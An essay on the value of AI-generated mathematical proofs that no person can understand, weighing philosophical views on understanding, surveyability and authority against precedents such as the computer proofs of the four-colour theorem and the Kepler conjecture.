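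The topologist William Thurston gave the best-known defence of the first claim in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994). He thought the controversy over the computer proof of the four-colour theorem had little to do with doubts about the theorem's truth and arose because people also wanted to understand it. He compared them to beginners who print out the first 10,000 primes and then find they have no use for the list. In a later exchange that Bessis recalls in *The fall of the theorem economy*, Thurston described the product of mathematics as "clarity and understanding". Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, calls theorems and proofs the residue of the work.

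Many mathematicians agree, at least when they describe their work to others. One of them, writing in Boston Review, found the word "understand" in nine out of ten grant abstracts from a single department. In September 2026, twenty-five Fields Medalists declared that solving problems is only a means to conceptual understanding. These statements are weak evidence of what drives people, because wanting understanding is more respectable than wanting a reputation. Thurston's list of primes is better evidence, since it is about what people do with answers once they have them. Even so, unexplained answers can be a good place to start. Gauss was a teenager when he guessed the prime number theorem from a table of primes. He valued the table because he could find a pattern in it, which fits Thurston's view.

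Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, give two reasons for the second claim. First, a correct proof may establish something that nobody wants to know. A computer can prove that 37 × 41 = 1,517 and go on producing such facts for ever. Second, the theorem may be interesting, but the proof doesn't show why it holds. *Accepted proofs* (2023) similarly finds little added value in hearing that a program has verified a proof, unless the reader learns something more.

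Length is only part of the problem. In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that a proof has to be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can check every step. The four-colour proof failed this test because it relied on a computer to check nearly two thousand cases. Tymoczko concluded that belief in the theorem rested partly on an experiment, namely running the program. Ludwig Wittgenstein had earlier used the word slightly differently. As Enayat (2026) explains in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*, Wittgenstein wanted a proof to be something that people can recognise and reproduce, however long it is.

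A proof can be short enough to read through and still make no sense. Gamburd cites the mathematician Akshay Venkatesh's example of a computer proof that a single axiom is enough to define a group. The proof has thirty lines, but Venkatesh found no two consecutive lines that a person could follow. Anyone can check that each line obeys the rules, as the person with Rav's oracle could, but the lines do not explain why the theorem is true.

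Mathematicians usually get their reasons from theories, which collect the concepts that many proofs have in common. Gamburd describes a test, proposed by the number theorist Peter Sarnak, of whether a machine could do without theories. Sarnak named it after AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. A prover would start with no outside data or theory and have to decide whether a conjecture of Ramanujan's is true.

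The conjecture is about the coefficients in the product

x(1 − x)²⁴(1 − x²)²⁴(1 − x³)²⁴ … = x − 24x² + 252x³ − …

Ramanujan guessed that for every prime p, the coefficient of xᵖ lies between −2p⁵√p and 2p⁵√p. For p = 2 the limits are about ±90.5 and the coefficient is −24. For p = 3 the limits are about ±842 and the coefficient is 252. Pierre Deligne proved this in 1974, using geometric ideas that Alexander Grothendieck and others had taken years to develop and that seem unrelated to the product.

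Sarnak expects a machine to fail this test. If one passed, he wrote, mathematicians would know that statements of great interest are true without knowing why, and would "have to rethink what mathematics is". The AI proofs of autumn 2026 did not meet his conditions, because the systems had learned from the mathematical literature. But the Riemann proof still left mathematicians in the position he described, with a result they know is true but cannot explain.

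Weatherall and Wolfson's main example for the third claim, that mistakes can help people to understand, is Poincaré's work on algebraic topology. He founded the field in 1895 with a paper full of errors, and wrote five supplements to repair it. Along the way, he asserted that a closed three-dimensional space must be a 3-sphere (the analogue, one dimension up, of the surface of a ball) if it has the same holes as one by his way of counting them. Then he found a counterexample, which we can build by gluing each face of a solid dodecahedron to the opposite face after a tenth of a turn. It has the same holes as a 3-sphere by his count, but it contains loops that will not shrink to a point. He therefore asked whether a space in which every loop does shrink has to be a 3-sphere. Weatherall and Wolfson count three Fields Medals for work that grew out of this question, and a fourth that Grigori Perelman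 declined.

They acknowledge that a wrong proof cannot justify a belief by itself, but argue that mathematicians learn from the whole process of defining things, guessing, failing and correcting, and that the finished proof is only one product of it. Poincaré's mistake supports this quite well. Other people could see what he had assumed and where it failed, so the mistake was useful in a way that a correct but unintelligible proof would not have been.

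The conclusion is less well supported. Weatherall and Wolfson define the value of a proof by what it does for mathematicians in their work, so it follows almost immediately that a proof no mathematician can understand has little value. They also claim that such proofs "do not contribute to the activity mathematicians are engaged in". This claim is too strong, as one of Euler's problems shows.

Euler found 65 numbers, the largest 1,848, that he could use to test whether large numbers are prime. A number works for this exactly when it is not of the form ab + bc + ca, with a, b and c three different positive whole numbers. (11 is of this form, with a = 1, b = 2 and c = 3, but 12 and 13 are not.) In 1973 Peter Weinberger showed that Euler's list is complete if the generalized Riemann hypothesis is true. For n to be on the list, two quantities attached to n have to be equal. One of them eventually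 outgrows the other, and if the hypothesis is true, this happens soon enough for people to check the remaining cases.

Since November 2026, mathematicians have known that Euler did not miss any. They can read Weinberger's argument and see how the answer depends on the distribution of primes, though they cannot yet explain why the primes are distributed that way. This is a contribution to mathematics by any ordinary standard. Weatherall and Wolfson concede that a bare truth may be useful for proving other things, and mathematicians have many theorems that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true".

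### Whether accepting an unreadable proof means submitting to authority

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, think proof is special because someone who reads one does not have to take anybody's word for the theorem. In practice mathematicians trust one another's results, but in principle any of them can go back and check. De Toffoli and Duede conclude that a proof has to be intelligible and shareable, because otherwise its readers would have to take the theorem on trust.

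Gamburd goes further and argues that mathematicians who accept an unreadable proof give up reason for authority. He cites the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who at forty came across Pythagoras' theorem in an open copy of Euclid and exclaimed that it was impossible. Hobbes then traced the proof back through earlier propositions until it convinced him. Gamburd thinks the Enlightenment took mathematics as its evidence that people could find out what was true in this way, without a priest or king to tell them.

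Gamburd calls a statement "revealed" if it is certifiably true but its believers cannot comprehend it and accept it on the authority of whoever or whatever certified it. The articles of medieval faith fit this description. Thomas Aquinas distinguished truths about God that reason could reach from truths that exceeded it. Ordinary believers received the second kind from a clergy, in a language they could not read. Gamburd fears that theorems will become like this, with Lean in place of Latin and an AI company's mathematicians as the clergy. He thinks the damage would come when people accept such a theorem by publishing it, giving it a prize and building on it, not when a machine produces it.

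One objection is that mathematicians already use results they have not checked. Gamburd replies that this trust is like accepting a promissory note, because anyone with the training can ask to see the proof. If nobody could ever follow the proof, the trust would have no backing.

The comparison works for most theorems, but some proofs are very hard to work through. The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups fills about ten thousand journal pages and might take a person a whole career to understand, though each page had an author who could explain it.

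Gamburd's claim about authority is weaker than his claim about reasons. In 1979, Tymoczko imagined something closer to real submission to authority. He described a community of Martian mathematicians in which a genius called Simon begins to leave out proofs, saying that they are too long and that he has checked them himself. The others accept his results because he is so eminent, and write "Simon says" where the proof should be. Tymoczko thought that the justification "by computer" had much the same form.

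But Simon's colleagues had only his word, whereas anyone with a large enough computer can download the Riemann proof and check it with a program from someone other than Anthropic, as Rubinstein did. They could even write the checker themselves, since the rules are public and fairly simple. They would be relying on the checker much as an astronomer relies on a telescope, with good evidence that it works. They would still not see why the theorem is true, but they would not have to take the company's word for it.

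The worry about a clergy is stronger. If people can learn what a proof means only by questioning a model that one company owns, that company decides who can ask and what they pay, even if an independent checker can verify the proof.

### The view that formal proof is what counts

Many philosophers and mathematicians hold what Weatherall and Wolfson call the Standard View, that an ordinary proof is good because a formal proof corresponds to it. Jeremy Avigad, one of its leading defenders, says that people justify a mathematical claim by proving it, and that they can turn a correct proof into a formal derivation with enough work. He adds that a formal derivation is enough by itself to justify the claim. On this view, an AI system that writes a formal proof supplies what mathematicians have only indicated in prose.

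This would explain why mathematicians nearly always come to agree about which published proofs are right, even though those proofs leave out steps and contain small mistakes. They would all be judging whether the same kind of formal proof exists.

Critics used to reply that the formal proofs were largely hypothetical. *Why Do We Believe Theorems?* (2014) argued that nobody had shown that a formal version of Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem could be written down and checked, even in theory, because there was no limit on how many intermediate steps the gaps might need. Defenders of the Standard View therefore could not legitimately appeal to such a proof. The objection's best example no longer supports it. Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, mentions hearing that Fermat's Last Theorem had been formalized in Lean.

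Weatherall and Wolfson explain such successes differently. They think of logic as a mathematical theory of how mathematicians reason, which logicians adjusted until it fitted. Mercury's orbit does not exactly match the one Newton's theory predicts, and we attribute the mismatch to the theory. Similarly, if mathematicians came to accept a proof that no known formal system could express, Weatherall and Wolfson expect that logicians would get excited and build a new system.

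They are probably right about that unlikely case. In ordinary cases, though, formal checking leads mathematicians to correct their own mistakes much more often than to correct the logic. Weatherall and Wolfson also write that people almost never settle a disagreement over a difficult proof by formalizing it. This was true for a long time, but in November 2026 a formal check persuaded the Lean and Mathlib communities of the Riemann hypothesis in a day.

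Even if Avigad is right, an unreadable proof may not give mathematicians everything they want. His view is about what justifies belief in a theorem. He also thinks mathematicians place great value on understanding, and he acknowledges that some well-known computer proofs provide little of it. He suggests formal proofs may offer a different kind of understanding. Weatherall and Wolfson accept that this could happen, and that parts of the Standard View are compatible with their own. Both sides could therefore say that the Riemann proof justifies belief in the theorem but does not yet explain it. They disagree about how much of the purpose of a proof is justification.

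### Truths beyond our understanding

Platonists believe that mathematical objects exist whether or not anyone thinks about them, so mathematicians discover theorems rather than invent them. This gives Platonists a reason to welcome even a truth that nobody can explain. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) imagines AI systems, arbitrarily powerful compared to people, reporting back on the "Platonic worlds". The reports would have practical and aesthetic value and give mathematicians new directions to think about.

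On this view, it is worth knowing that the Riemann hypothesis is true even if nobody can follow the proof, much as it is worth knowing that a distant planet has oceans even if nobody will ever go there. Euler's list of 65 numbers is a good example, since it was complete all along and people had wondered about it for more than two centuries.

But Platonists do not have to think that bare truths are enough. Klainerman believes that mathematics is part of an objective reality beyond the physical world, and that the deeper goal is to understand it. Hardy, also a Platonist, compared a mathematician in his 1928 lecture to an observer who picks out a peak in a distant mountain range and then points until his pupil sees it too. The peak in Hardy's comparison is real, but the pupil still has to see it. Gamburd quotes a similar image from the mathematician Hugo Duminil-Copin, who said that being dropped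 on the summit of Everest from the air is rather different from climbing it.

In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind agrees with the Fields medallists that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but thinks that what counts as understanding changes. Mathematicians moved from geometric constructions to symbols, then to numerical algorithms and computer-assisted proofs. They also accepted the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which is too large for any individual to absorb fully. Nguyen expects that it may take a community of mathematicians to interpret what an AI system produces, and he does not think this is necessarily a fault.

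A village of readers is a serious possibility. At a line a minute, a thousand people could divide up the original Riemann proof and finish reading it in about seven working weeks. But there might still be nobody who understood the theorem, because each reader would know only that their own 17,000 lines follow from lines other people had read. Specialists in the classification could summarise their parts for one another in terms of shared ideas, which is how the community can be said to understand it. The village would have to find such ideas in the machine's proof before its readers could do the same.

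Yu and Jia describe a more impatient position they call accelerationist. Its supporters point out that people used calculus for more than a century before anyone made it rigorous, and they hope that a big enough collection of formal theorems will lead to new intuitions. Calculus seems to me to be the opposite case, because Newton and his successors had good intuitions but lacked rigorous proofs, whereas someone with an unreadable formal proof has the rigour but lacks the intuitions. Formal proofs may still lead to intuitions, but the history of calculus is not evidence that they can.

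### Machines that explain as well as prove

In the second response, Doğan raises the simpler objection that machines will both prove theorems and explain them. If so, mathematicians need not choose between AI proofs and understanding. A system could find a proof too long for anyone to read, look for the ideas in it and teach them to people.

After Gowers pressed them on this case, Weatherall and Wolfson imagined an AI system that develops a body of new theorems and then produces textbooks, video lectures and question-and-answer sessions about them. They accept that this could help people as a good teacher does, but maintain that the text is "essentially sterile" and that any contribution to mathematics comes from what mathematicians think of when they read it.

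One of their reviewers asked whether a well-written AI proof would be worth more than the work of a lone genius who solves the same problem and never tells anyone. They answered that mathematics is a group activity, and that the AI proof would have value only if it got people to engage with it as they do with one another's work.

This is a reasonable account of how books work, but it applies equally to books by people. Nobody gains understanding from Euler's papers without reading them. If readers can get the same understanding from an AI textbook as from a human one, the AI textbook is just as good by Weatherall and Wolfson's own standard. Their answer seems to concede most of Doğan's point.

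They have two further reasons for doubt. One is that a language model predicts what mathematicians have already found interesting, while mathematicians' interests change as they learn. This argument was more persuasive when language models did little but imitate text. Systems that learn from a proof checker's results can find arguments that no one has written, and Alpöge credits Claude with the central idea of the Riemann proof. It is less clear that such systems can identify which new ideas are worth having, since no checker exists for that.

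The other reason is that even if mathematicians constantly told the system what interested them, it would prove theorems for "the wrong reasons", since new ideas are supposed to come from people's growing understanding of the old ones. This implies that people should make the discoveries themselves, which may be right, but is a separate question from whether they understand the results. Someone who wants to know why the primes behave as they do should be glad of a clear explanation from any source, unless they also want to be the one who finds it.

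Much depends on how good the explanations are. At the end of 2026, AI systems could help experts write guides to the Riemann proof but could not help them explain its hardest steps. If the systems improve enough, proofs that nobody understands might be a brief stage in the history of mathematics. Some theorems could still have a best explanation that is too complicated for us, and Doğan's objection does not address those.

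### Whether people would carry on

Suppose the goal of mathematics is understanding, and nobody can understand a particular proof. Some people might try harder to understand it. Others might turn to smaller questions they can follow, or decide there is no point in continuing. We can't infer how many people would respond in each way from the goal of mathematics alone.

People often treat the two questions as one. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* confidently predicts that people will not stop doing mathematics, partly because they will always want to understand. But wanting to understand is not always enough to make somebody spend ten years trying, especially if a machine may explain the answer next month.

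This also does not mean that mathematicians should keep some problems for themselves. András Juhász of Oxford argues in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that they should preserve people's ability to understand and explore mathematics, but not leave problems unsolved to protect a familiar way of working. He thinks that he and his colleagues fear for their jobs, and that public statements often mix up this fear with the aims of research.

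In Proofs and Prompts' *Let us not become strangers to Mathematics* (2026), Arpan Sadhukhan, a postdoctoral researcher in India, writes that he can enjoy discovering an idea for himself even when it is already known, but is happier when it seems to be new. He has used AI heavily in a few of his papers and can feel the difference. An unreadable proof would leave the first pleasure intact, since the explanation would still be there to discover. It might well remove the second, and he worries that fewer people will then have a reason to learn the subject.

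A month after OpenAI's mass release of papers in October, Karagila (2026), in *Blog posts from 2026*, reported that nobody had left mathematics, but that most of the mathematicians he had talked to were in no particular rush to read the papers. Some were debating whether they needed to decipher them at all. A month is too short to show whether people will change careers, but these reactions are a little evidence that mathematicians who say they value understanding will not automatically try to understand whatever a machine gives them.

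Thurston's essay describes a better test, which involved no machines. In the 1970s he proved a series of strong theorems about foliations, which are ways of filling a space with layers. Within a few years, people were leaving the field, and mathematicians told him they were advising students to stay away because he was "cleaning it out". Thurston thought the subject still had good questions. He blamed his papers, which were hard to read unless you already shared his way of thinking, and his assumption that other people mainly wanted answers. "More than the knowledge, people want personal understanding", he wrote, and they also needed credit for theorems of their own.

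When Thurston moved to three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into explaining his ideas and giving others the tools to use them, and that field grew. This is one man's recollection, and the two subjects differed in other ways. But it is evidence that many answers arriving quickly can drive people out of a field even when a human understands every proof, and that good explanations can help keep them. The people who left foliations could move to other areas of mathematics, where Thurston had not already solved the problems.

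## What mathematicians have done after a computer settled a question

Earlier computer proofs are a closer precedent for the AI proofs of 2026 than Thurston's proofs are. They settled well-known questions with calculations that nobody could follow from beginning to end, whereas the people who left Thurston's field could have read his proofs with enough work. The first famous computer proof is fifty years old, so there has been plenty of time to see what people did next.

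### How people and a computer divided the four-colour proof

In 1852 Francis Guthrie noticed that four colours were enough to colour a map of the English counties so that no two neighbours matched, and wondered whether this was true of every map. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that it is. Their strategy goes back to a failed proof that Alfred Kempe published in 1879.

Kempe's argument is easiest to follow if we draw a point for each country and join the points of neighbouring countries. If some maps need five colours, we can choose one with as few points as possible. Removing any point leaves a map that needs only four colours, and we then have to find a colour for the removed point. A formula of Euler's guarantees that some point has at most five neighbours, so we remove that one. If it has three or fewer, a colour is always free. Suppose it has four, coloured red, blue,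 green and yellow in that order around it. We follow every chain of alternating red and green points that starts at the red neighbour. If no chain reaches the green neighbour, we can swap red and green along all of them, which frees red for the removed point. If a chain does reach it, that chain and the removed point form a loop that separates the blue neighbour from the yellow one. We can then swap blue and yellow on the blue neighbour's chains without changing the yellow neighbour, which frees blue.

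A point with five neighbours can need two swaps, and in 1890 Percy Heawood showed that the two can interfere with each other. Appel and Haken got round this by using 1,482 larger clusters of points, an approach that Heinrich Heesch had developed over decades. They showed, largely by hand, that any smallest counterexample would have to contain at least one of the clusters. They needed a computer to show that none of the clusters can occur in a smallest counterexample. The largest clusters have a ring of 14 points around them, and Thomas writes in *An update on the Four-Color Theorem* that such a ring has almost 200,000 colourings to check. Gamburd cites Haken's estimate that a person would need about 3,000 hours to deal with one cluster of this size.

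People understood the strategy, but nobody could see why all the clusters turned out as they did. Haken told a congress in 1978 that the computer could also have printed the complete proof, on perhaps 30,000 pages, "but who wanted to see it?"

The mathematician Paul Halmos complained that the computer proof of the four-color theorem relied, in effect, on an oracle. *Coloring graphs using topology* (2014) quotes him as saying that humanity "learned mighty little from the proof". When somebody asked the mathematician and philosopher Gian-Carlo Rota whether a computer had settled the question, he answered "Not really", because a problem interested him only if it led to ideas. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, argued instead in a *Letter to Mathematical Intelligencer* (1986) that using the computer more would produce a more intelligible proof. He proposed using a single program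 that had itself been proved correct.

### Fifty years of new proofs

At first, people mostly worried about whether Appel and Haken's proof was right. The two admitted in 1986 that few mathematicians had read their papers in any detail. The papers contained 50 pages of text and diagrams, 85 pages with nearly 2,500 more diagrams, and 400 pages on microfiche. Ulrich Schmidt, a student, spent a year on the proof for a master's thesis and got through about 40 percent of one part. He corrected 15 errors, as Morris Hirsch relates in *Responses to "Theoretical Mathematics"*, a collection of letters from 1994. Another reader found one more error in 1984, but none of the errors was fatal.

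Thomas and three colleagues, Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders and Paul Seymour, also tried to check the proof. They soon gave up and wrote their own, which they published in 1997. Their announcement, *A new proof of the four-colour theorem* (1996), describes it as simpler but "still using a computer". The new proof has 633 clusters and 32 rules for finding them in a map, compared with 487 rules in Appel and Haken's proof. The computer's argument that every map contains one of the clusters runs to 13,000 lines. A person could check any one of these lines, but Thomas writes that checking them all would take more persistence than he and his colleagues possessed. His students and others wrote independent programs, which confirmed the results.

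Mathematicians accepted this version at once, according to Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026). By then they had begun to develop habits for dealing with computer proofs. *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (Klowden and Tao, 2026) lists some of these, such as publishing the code, separating the computed steps from the rest of the argument and comparing the output with known results.

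In 2005 the computer scientist Georges Gonthier finished a formal proof of the four-colour theorem. *Context-Free Language Theory Formalization* (2015) puts its length at about 60,000 lines and 2,500 lemmas. Gonthier wanted to know how far methods for proving programs correct had come, not why four colours are enough. He started in 2000 with part of an existing four-colour program and proved it correct, but then could not be sure that he had correctly stated what the program was supposed to do. The only way to settle that was to formalize the whole theorem.

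Two further proofs have more clusters. John Steinberger's *An Unavoidable Set of D-Reducible Configurations* (2009) has 2,822, all of the most basic type. Using only that type makes the argument technically simpler but takes more computer time. The most recent proof, in Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues' *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations* (2026), has more than 8,200.

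Inoue and colleagues wanted a faster way to colour actual maps. The method from 1997 finds one cluster, removes it and searches again, which takes about n² steps for a map with n points. They proved that every large map contains many clusters that do not touch, so a program can remove them all at once, and the number of steps falls to about n log n. For a million points, that is roughly twenty million steps instead of a trillion, ignoring constant factors. To find enough clusters, they had to search the "flat" regions that earlier proofs could ignore, where every point has exactly six neighbours.

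The work took the six of them nearly a decade and gave the computer a larger share of the proof than before. The program sorts more than 2¹⁰⁰ possible neighbourhoods into clusters it can handle, and Inoue and colleagues note that no person needs to look at the clusters. They still intend people to read and understand everything except the program's output. They argue that a well-written program can be easier to understand than the same analysis done by hand, which is close to McCarthy's view.

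People have kept working on the four-colour theorem in the half century since a computer settled it, but for several reasons, including doubts about the first proof, interest in software and the wish for a faster algorithm. None of the new proofs gives a short reason why four colours are enough.

### The search for a proof without a computer

Some people are still looking for that reason. Carsten Thomassen, one of the six, told Quanta Magazine that he would like a proof that doesn't use a computer and "will never stop thinking about that". Paul Erdős wrote in 1991 that he would be much happier with such a proof but accepted the existing one, saying that beggars cannot be choosers.

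People outside the profession are also looking for a proof of the four-color theorem that humans can check. *A Human-Checkable Four-Color Theorem Proof* (Barbosa, 2017) announces a short proof that anyone could check, and went through nineteen versions in under two and a half years. *A Constructive Proof of the Four-Color Theorem* (Ding, 2026) offers a proof that avoids the usual clusters. Mathematicians have accepted neither. Inoue and colleagues remark that people have regularly published incorrect proofs for more than a century, and that every correct proof uses a computer.

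Nobody knows whether the four-color theorem has a readable proof. Vervloesem (2007), in *Reply to Insall and Shipman on "100-year thesis" for computer proofs*, quotes Halmos's 1990 prediction that within a hundred years the theorem would be an exercise for first-year graduate students, provable in a couple of pages. Appel and Haken thought that a clever high-school student might one day find a short proof, but also that such a proof might not exist.

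Mathematicians have sometimes replaced a computer proof with one they could follow. In 1977 Jeffrey Leon and Charles Sims used a computer to show that an enormous group called the baby monster exists. A few years later Robert Griess constructed an even larger group, the monster, by hand, and the baby monster can be obtained from part of it. This precedent offers some hope for a readable proof of the four-colour theorem, but not much, because fifty years of attempts have failed.

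### Whether graph colouring shrank

Mathematicians kept studying how to colour graphs, which are networks of points, after the field's most famous problem was solved in 1976. Counting papers would tell us little about this because all of mathematics has grown since then, so it is more useful to look at the problems people chose.

Some mathematicians have used the four-colour theorem without needing to know why it is true. Robertson, Seymour and Thomas did this in 1993, when they proved one case of a much more general conjecture that Hugo Hadwiger proposed in 1943. Hadwiger conjectured that t colours are enough for a graph if deleting pieces of it and merging neighbouring points can never produce t + 1 points that are all joined to one another. For the case t = 5, they showed that a smallest counterexample would contain a point whose removal leaves a graph that can be drawn in the plane without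 crossings. By the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough for that graph, and the removed point can have the fifth, so there is no counterexample. At that point they had not yet published their own proof of the four-colour theorem.

Other mathematicians needed the method of the proof. In 1977, the year after Appel and Haken's announcement, Stanley Fiorini and Robin Wilson asked which maps can be coloured with four colours in only one way, apart from exchanging the names of the colours. You can make such a map by starting with four points that are all joined to one another, then repeatedly adding a new point inside a triangle and joining it to the three corners. Each new point has to take the one colour that the corners do not use. Fiorini and Wilson conjectured that every such map with at least four points can be made this way. Thomas's student Tom Fowler proved it by extending the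 1997 proof, which he could not have done knowing only that the four colour theorem was true. Heesch's technique for showing that every map contains one of the clusters has also become a standard tool in the subject.

Mathematicians also found new questions. In the 1970s, several began to study maps in which each country has its own list of permitted colours. Margit Voigt showed in 1993 that lists of four colours are not always enough, and in 1994 Thomassen gave a short proof that lists of five are. In 1995 Tommy Jensen and Bjarne Toft published a book of about two hundred unsolved colouring problems.

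### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler claimed that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges, which fills about 74 percent of space. In 1998 Thomas Hales and his student Samuel Ferguson announced a proof. They reduced the problem to about 5,000 local arrangements of spheres that might do better, then used a computer to rule these out by solving around 100,000 linear optimization problems.

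The *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading mathematics journal, appointed twelve referees to check Thomas Hales's computer-assisted proof of the Kepler conjecture. After four years, their leader, Gábor Fejes Tóth, reported that they were 99 percent certain the proof was correct but could not vouch for all the computer calculations. The editor told Hales that the referees had run out of energy. The journal published the written part of the proof in 2005.

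Hales had started a project called Flyspeck in 2003 to produce a formal proof, and his team finished it in August 2014. Gamburd recalls that Hales then told *New Scientist* that the referees' opinion about the proof's correctness "no longer matters". Gamburd also cites the mathematician Michael Harris's remark that nobody claimed the exercise had made anyone wiser.

Harris's remark seems a little unfair, because even a project aimed purely at certainty gave people a reason to rethink the proof. To write the formal proof, Hales reorganised the argument around a simpler way of dividing up space, due to Christian Marchal. In 2012 Hales used related methods to prove another old conjecture, that if every sphere in a packing touches twelve others, the spheres must lie in flat hexagonal layers. He has also hoped for a more elegant proof of the Kepler conjecture. In a passage from 2003 that Vervloesem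 quotes, he suggests that the conjecture might eventually become one of a large family of optimization problems that a general method can solve, in which case its proof could be short.

Other mathematicians worked on packings in higher dimensions, where the corresponding questions were still open. In 2003 Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies published a way to limit how dense a packing can be. Any function that meets certain conditions gives an upper limit, and a well-chosen function gives a low one. In eight dimensions, their best limit was within about one part in a million of the density of a known packing. They suspected that some function would give exactly that density, but they could not write it down. Maryna Viazovska found one in 2016 and proved, in a paper of about twenty pages, that the known packing is the densest. It fills π⁴/384 of the space, or about 25 percent. A week later she and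 four colleagues settled dimension 24 in the same way. In three dimensions, the limit Cohn and Elkies found is about 78 percent, so their method doesn't give a short proof of the Kepler conjecture.

Viazovska was working on an open packing problem, and there was already good numerical evidence that it had a beautiful answer. It would therefore be wrong to say that people came to packing problems because Hales's proof was unsatisfying. It would also be hard to argue from her work that his proof put people off them.

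### The Boolean Pythagorean triples

The 200-terabyte proof about colouring whole numbers is a purer example, because it includes almost no human argument about why the result holds. In the 1980s Ronald Graham offered $100 to anyone who could determine whether the whole numbers can be coloured red and blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² are all the same colour. Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed in 2016 that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825.

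Seven pairs of smaller numbers form a triple with 7,825, including 625 and 7,800, and 5,180 and 5,865. If both numbers in one pair are red, 7,825 cannot be red, and if both numbers in another are blue, it cannot be blue. The computer showed that every acceptable colouring of the first 7,824 numbers contains a red pair and a blue pair of this kind, leaving no colour for 7,825. It split the problem into about a trillion cases, which took two days on 800 processors, and used no general principle to arrive at 7,825.

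Graham paid the prize he had offered. Other researchers then checked the result with a formally verified program. Heule moved on to a similar problem about sums, in which no three numbers of the same colour may satisfy a + b = c. In 2017 he showed that five colours are enough for the numbers 1 to 160 but not for 1 to 161, with a proof ten times as large as the earlier one.

Hardly anyone seems to have looked for a deeper reason behind the number 7,825. There may well be none, and 7,825 may just be where the restrictions happen to become too tight. The more interesting question is whether a matching triple is unavoidable with any finite number of colours, and the computer search did not help answer it. In 2023 Nikos Frantzikinakis, Oleksiy Klurman and Joel Moreira used ideas from number theory that people can read to prove a partial result, that with any finite number of colours some triple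 must have two members of the same colour.

Mathematicians therefore looked for explanations of only some of the unexplained results. They kept returning to the four-colour theorem, which is so simple to state that many of them feel it must have a simple reason, but they left 7,825 alone. An AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis is more like the four-colour theorem in this respect, while many of the hundreds of results that OpenAI released in October may be more like 7,825.

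### Proving known theorems again

Mathematicians also re-prove theorems that already have readable proofs. An extreme case is the law of quadratic reciprocity, which Gauss first proved in 1796. It concerns whether a prime p leaves the same remainder as some square number when divided by another prime q. For example, 5 leaves the same remainder as 4² = 16 when divided by 11. The law says that if both primes are odd, swapping p and q gives the same answer, unless both leave remainder 3 when divided by 4, in which case it gives the opposite answer.

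Gauss found eight proofs of this law, and the historian of number theory Franz Lemmermeyer has listed well over two hundred. Nobody doubted the law after Gauss proved it. He kept looking for new proofs partly because he wanted similar laws for cubes and fourth powers, and hoped that one of the proofs would extend to them.

The logician John Dawson collected mathematicians' reasons for proving a theorem again in a 2006 paper and later in a book, *Why Prove It Again?* Some want to fill a gap, remove an unnecessary assumption or simplify the argument. Others want to show what a new technique can do, or to avoid tools that seem foreign to the theorem, such as calculus in a proof about whole numbers. A second proof can also make people more confident in the first, much as a second experiment does. Some mathematicians think differently from the author and need an argument that suits them. Most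 of these reasons still apply when a machine produced the first proof, and filling gaps and simplifying the argument become more important.

The classification of finite simple groups shows how much effort mathematicians will put into making a proof easier to follow. About a hundred authors wrote the original ten thousand pages. Daniel Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon set out to write a single, better organised version, partly to get the proof written down properly while people who understood it were still alive. The first volume appeared in 1994, two years after Gorenstein died. By 2023 the series had reached ten volumes and was still unfinished. Gamburd sees the project as a community refusing to accept a proof that no one person could hold in mind.

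But people understood every part of the original classification, so the new authors knew which ideas to keep. The example is good evidence that some mathematicians will spend thirty years making a settled theorem easier to understand. It is weak evidence that many would, because only a handful of specialists did the work.

### Why mathematicians read proofs

Keith Weber and Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos, who study mathematics education at Rutgers University, have asked mathematicians what they want from a published proof. In 2011 they reported interviews with nine mathematicians. They then used the answers to write an online survey, which 118 people at leading US mathematics departments completed, and published the results in 2014.

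The respondents said they commonly read a colleague's published proof to gain insight, such as a method they could use in their own work, rather than to check that it was correct. They concentrated on the main ideas and tried out difficult steps on examples. They often trusted that the proof was correct because of the reputation of the author and the journal. They read papers quite differently when refereeing them.

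If this is right, a proof assistant takes over the checking that most readers already left to others. It gives them better assurance that a proof is correct than a journal's reputation does, but an unreadable proof doesn't give them the ideas they opened the paper to find. We would expect mathematicians to cite the Riemann proof with confidence and look for ideas in other papers.

The survey is limited because respondents chose whether to answer and reported their own habits. "I trust famous authors" is easier to believe than "I read for insight" because it doesn't flatter the person saying it. All the respondents also had in mind proofs that a person had written and expected others to read. Their answers show what readers look for when they expect to find it, but not how long they would keep looking in a million lines of machine-written code.

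### How far the old cases are a guide

Mathematicians kept working on map colouring and sphere packing after computers settled questions in those fields, and the computers' answers sometimes created more work for them. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes people will go on doing mathematics, but the evidence favours those who continued, because they published papers. Anyone who was working on the four-colour problem in 1976 and gave up mathematics in disappointment would have left much less evidence.

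Computers also settled only a few famous problems between 1976 and 2016, so specialists could give each proof years of attention. Even so, the referees of the Kepler proof ran out of energy after four years. In October 2026, by contrast, OpenAI released 377 results at once.

In the two best-known cases, people had also designed the strategy. Gamburd emphasises this, arguing that the machine did more at each stage but a person always understood why the theorem was true. That is too generous to the four-colour proof, which gave Halmos and many others no satisfying reason why the theorem was true. But Thomas and his colleagues could put Appel and Haken's papers aside and write a better proof because they already knew how such a proof should go. People who want to rewrite an AI's proof may first have to work out its strategy from the code, as they are now doing with parts of the Riemann proof.

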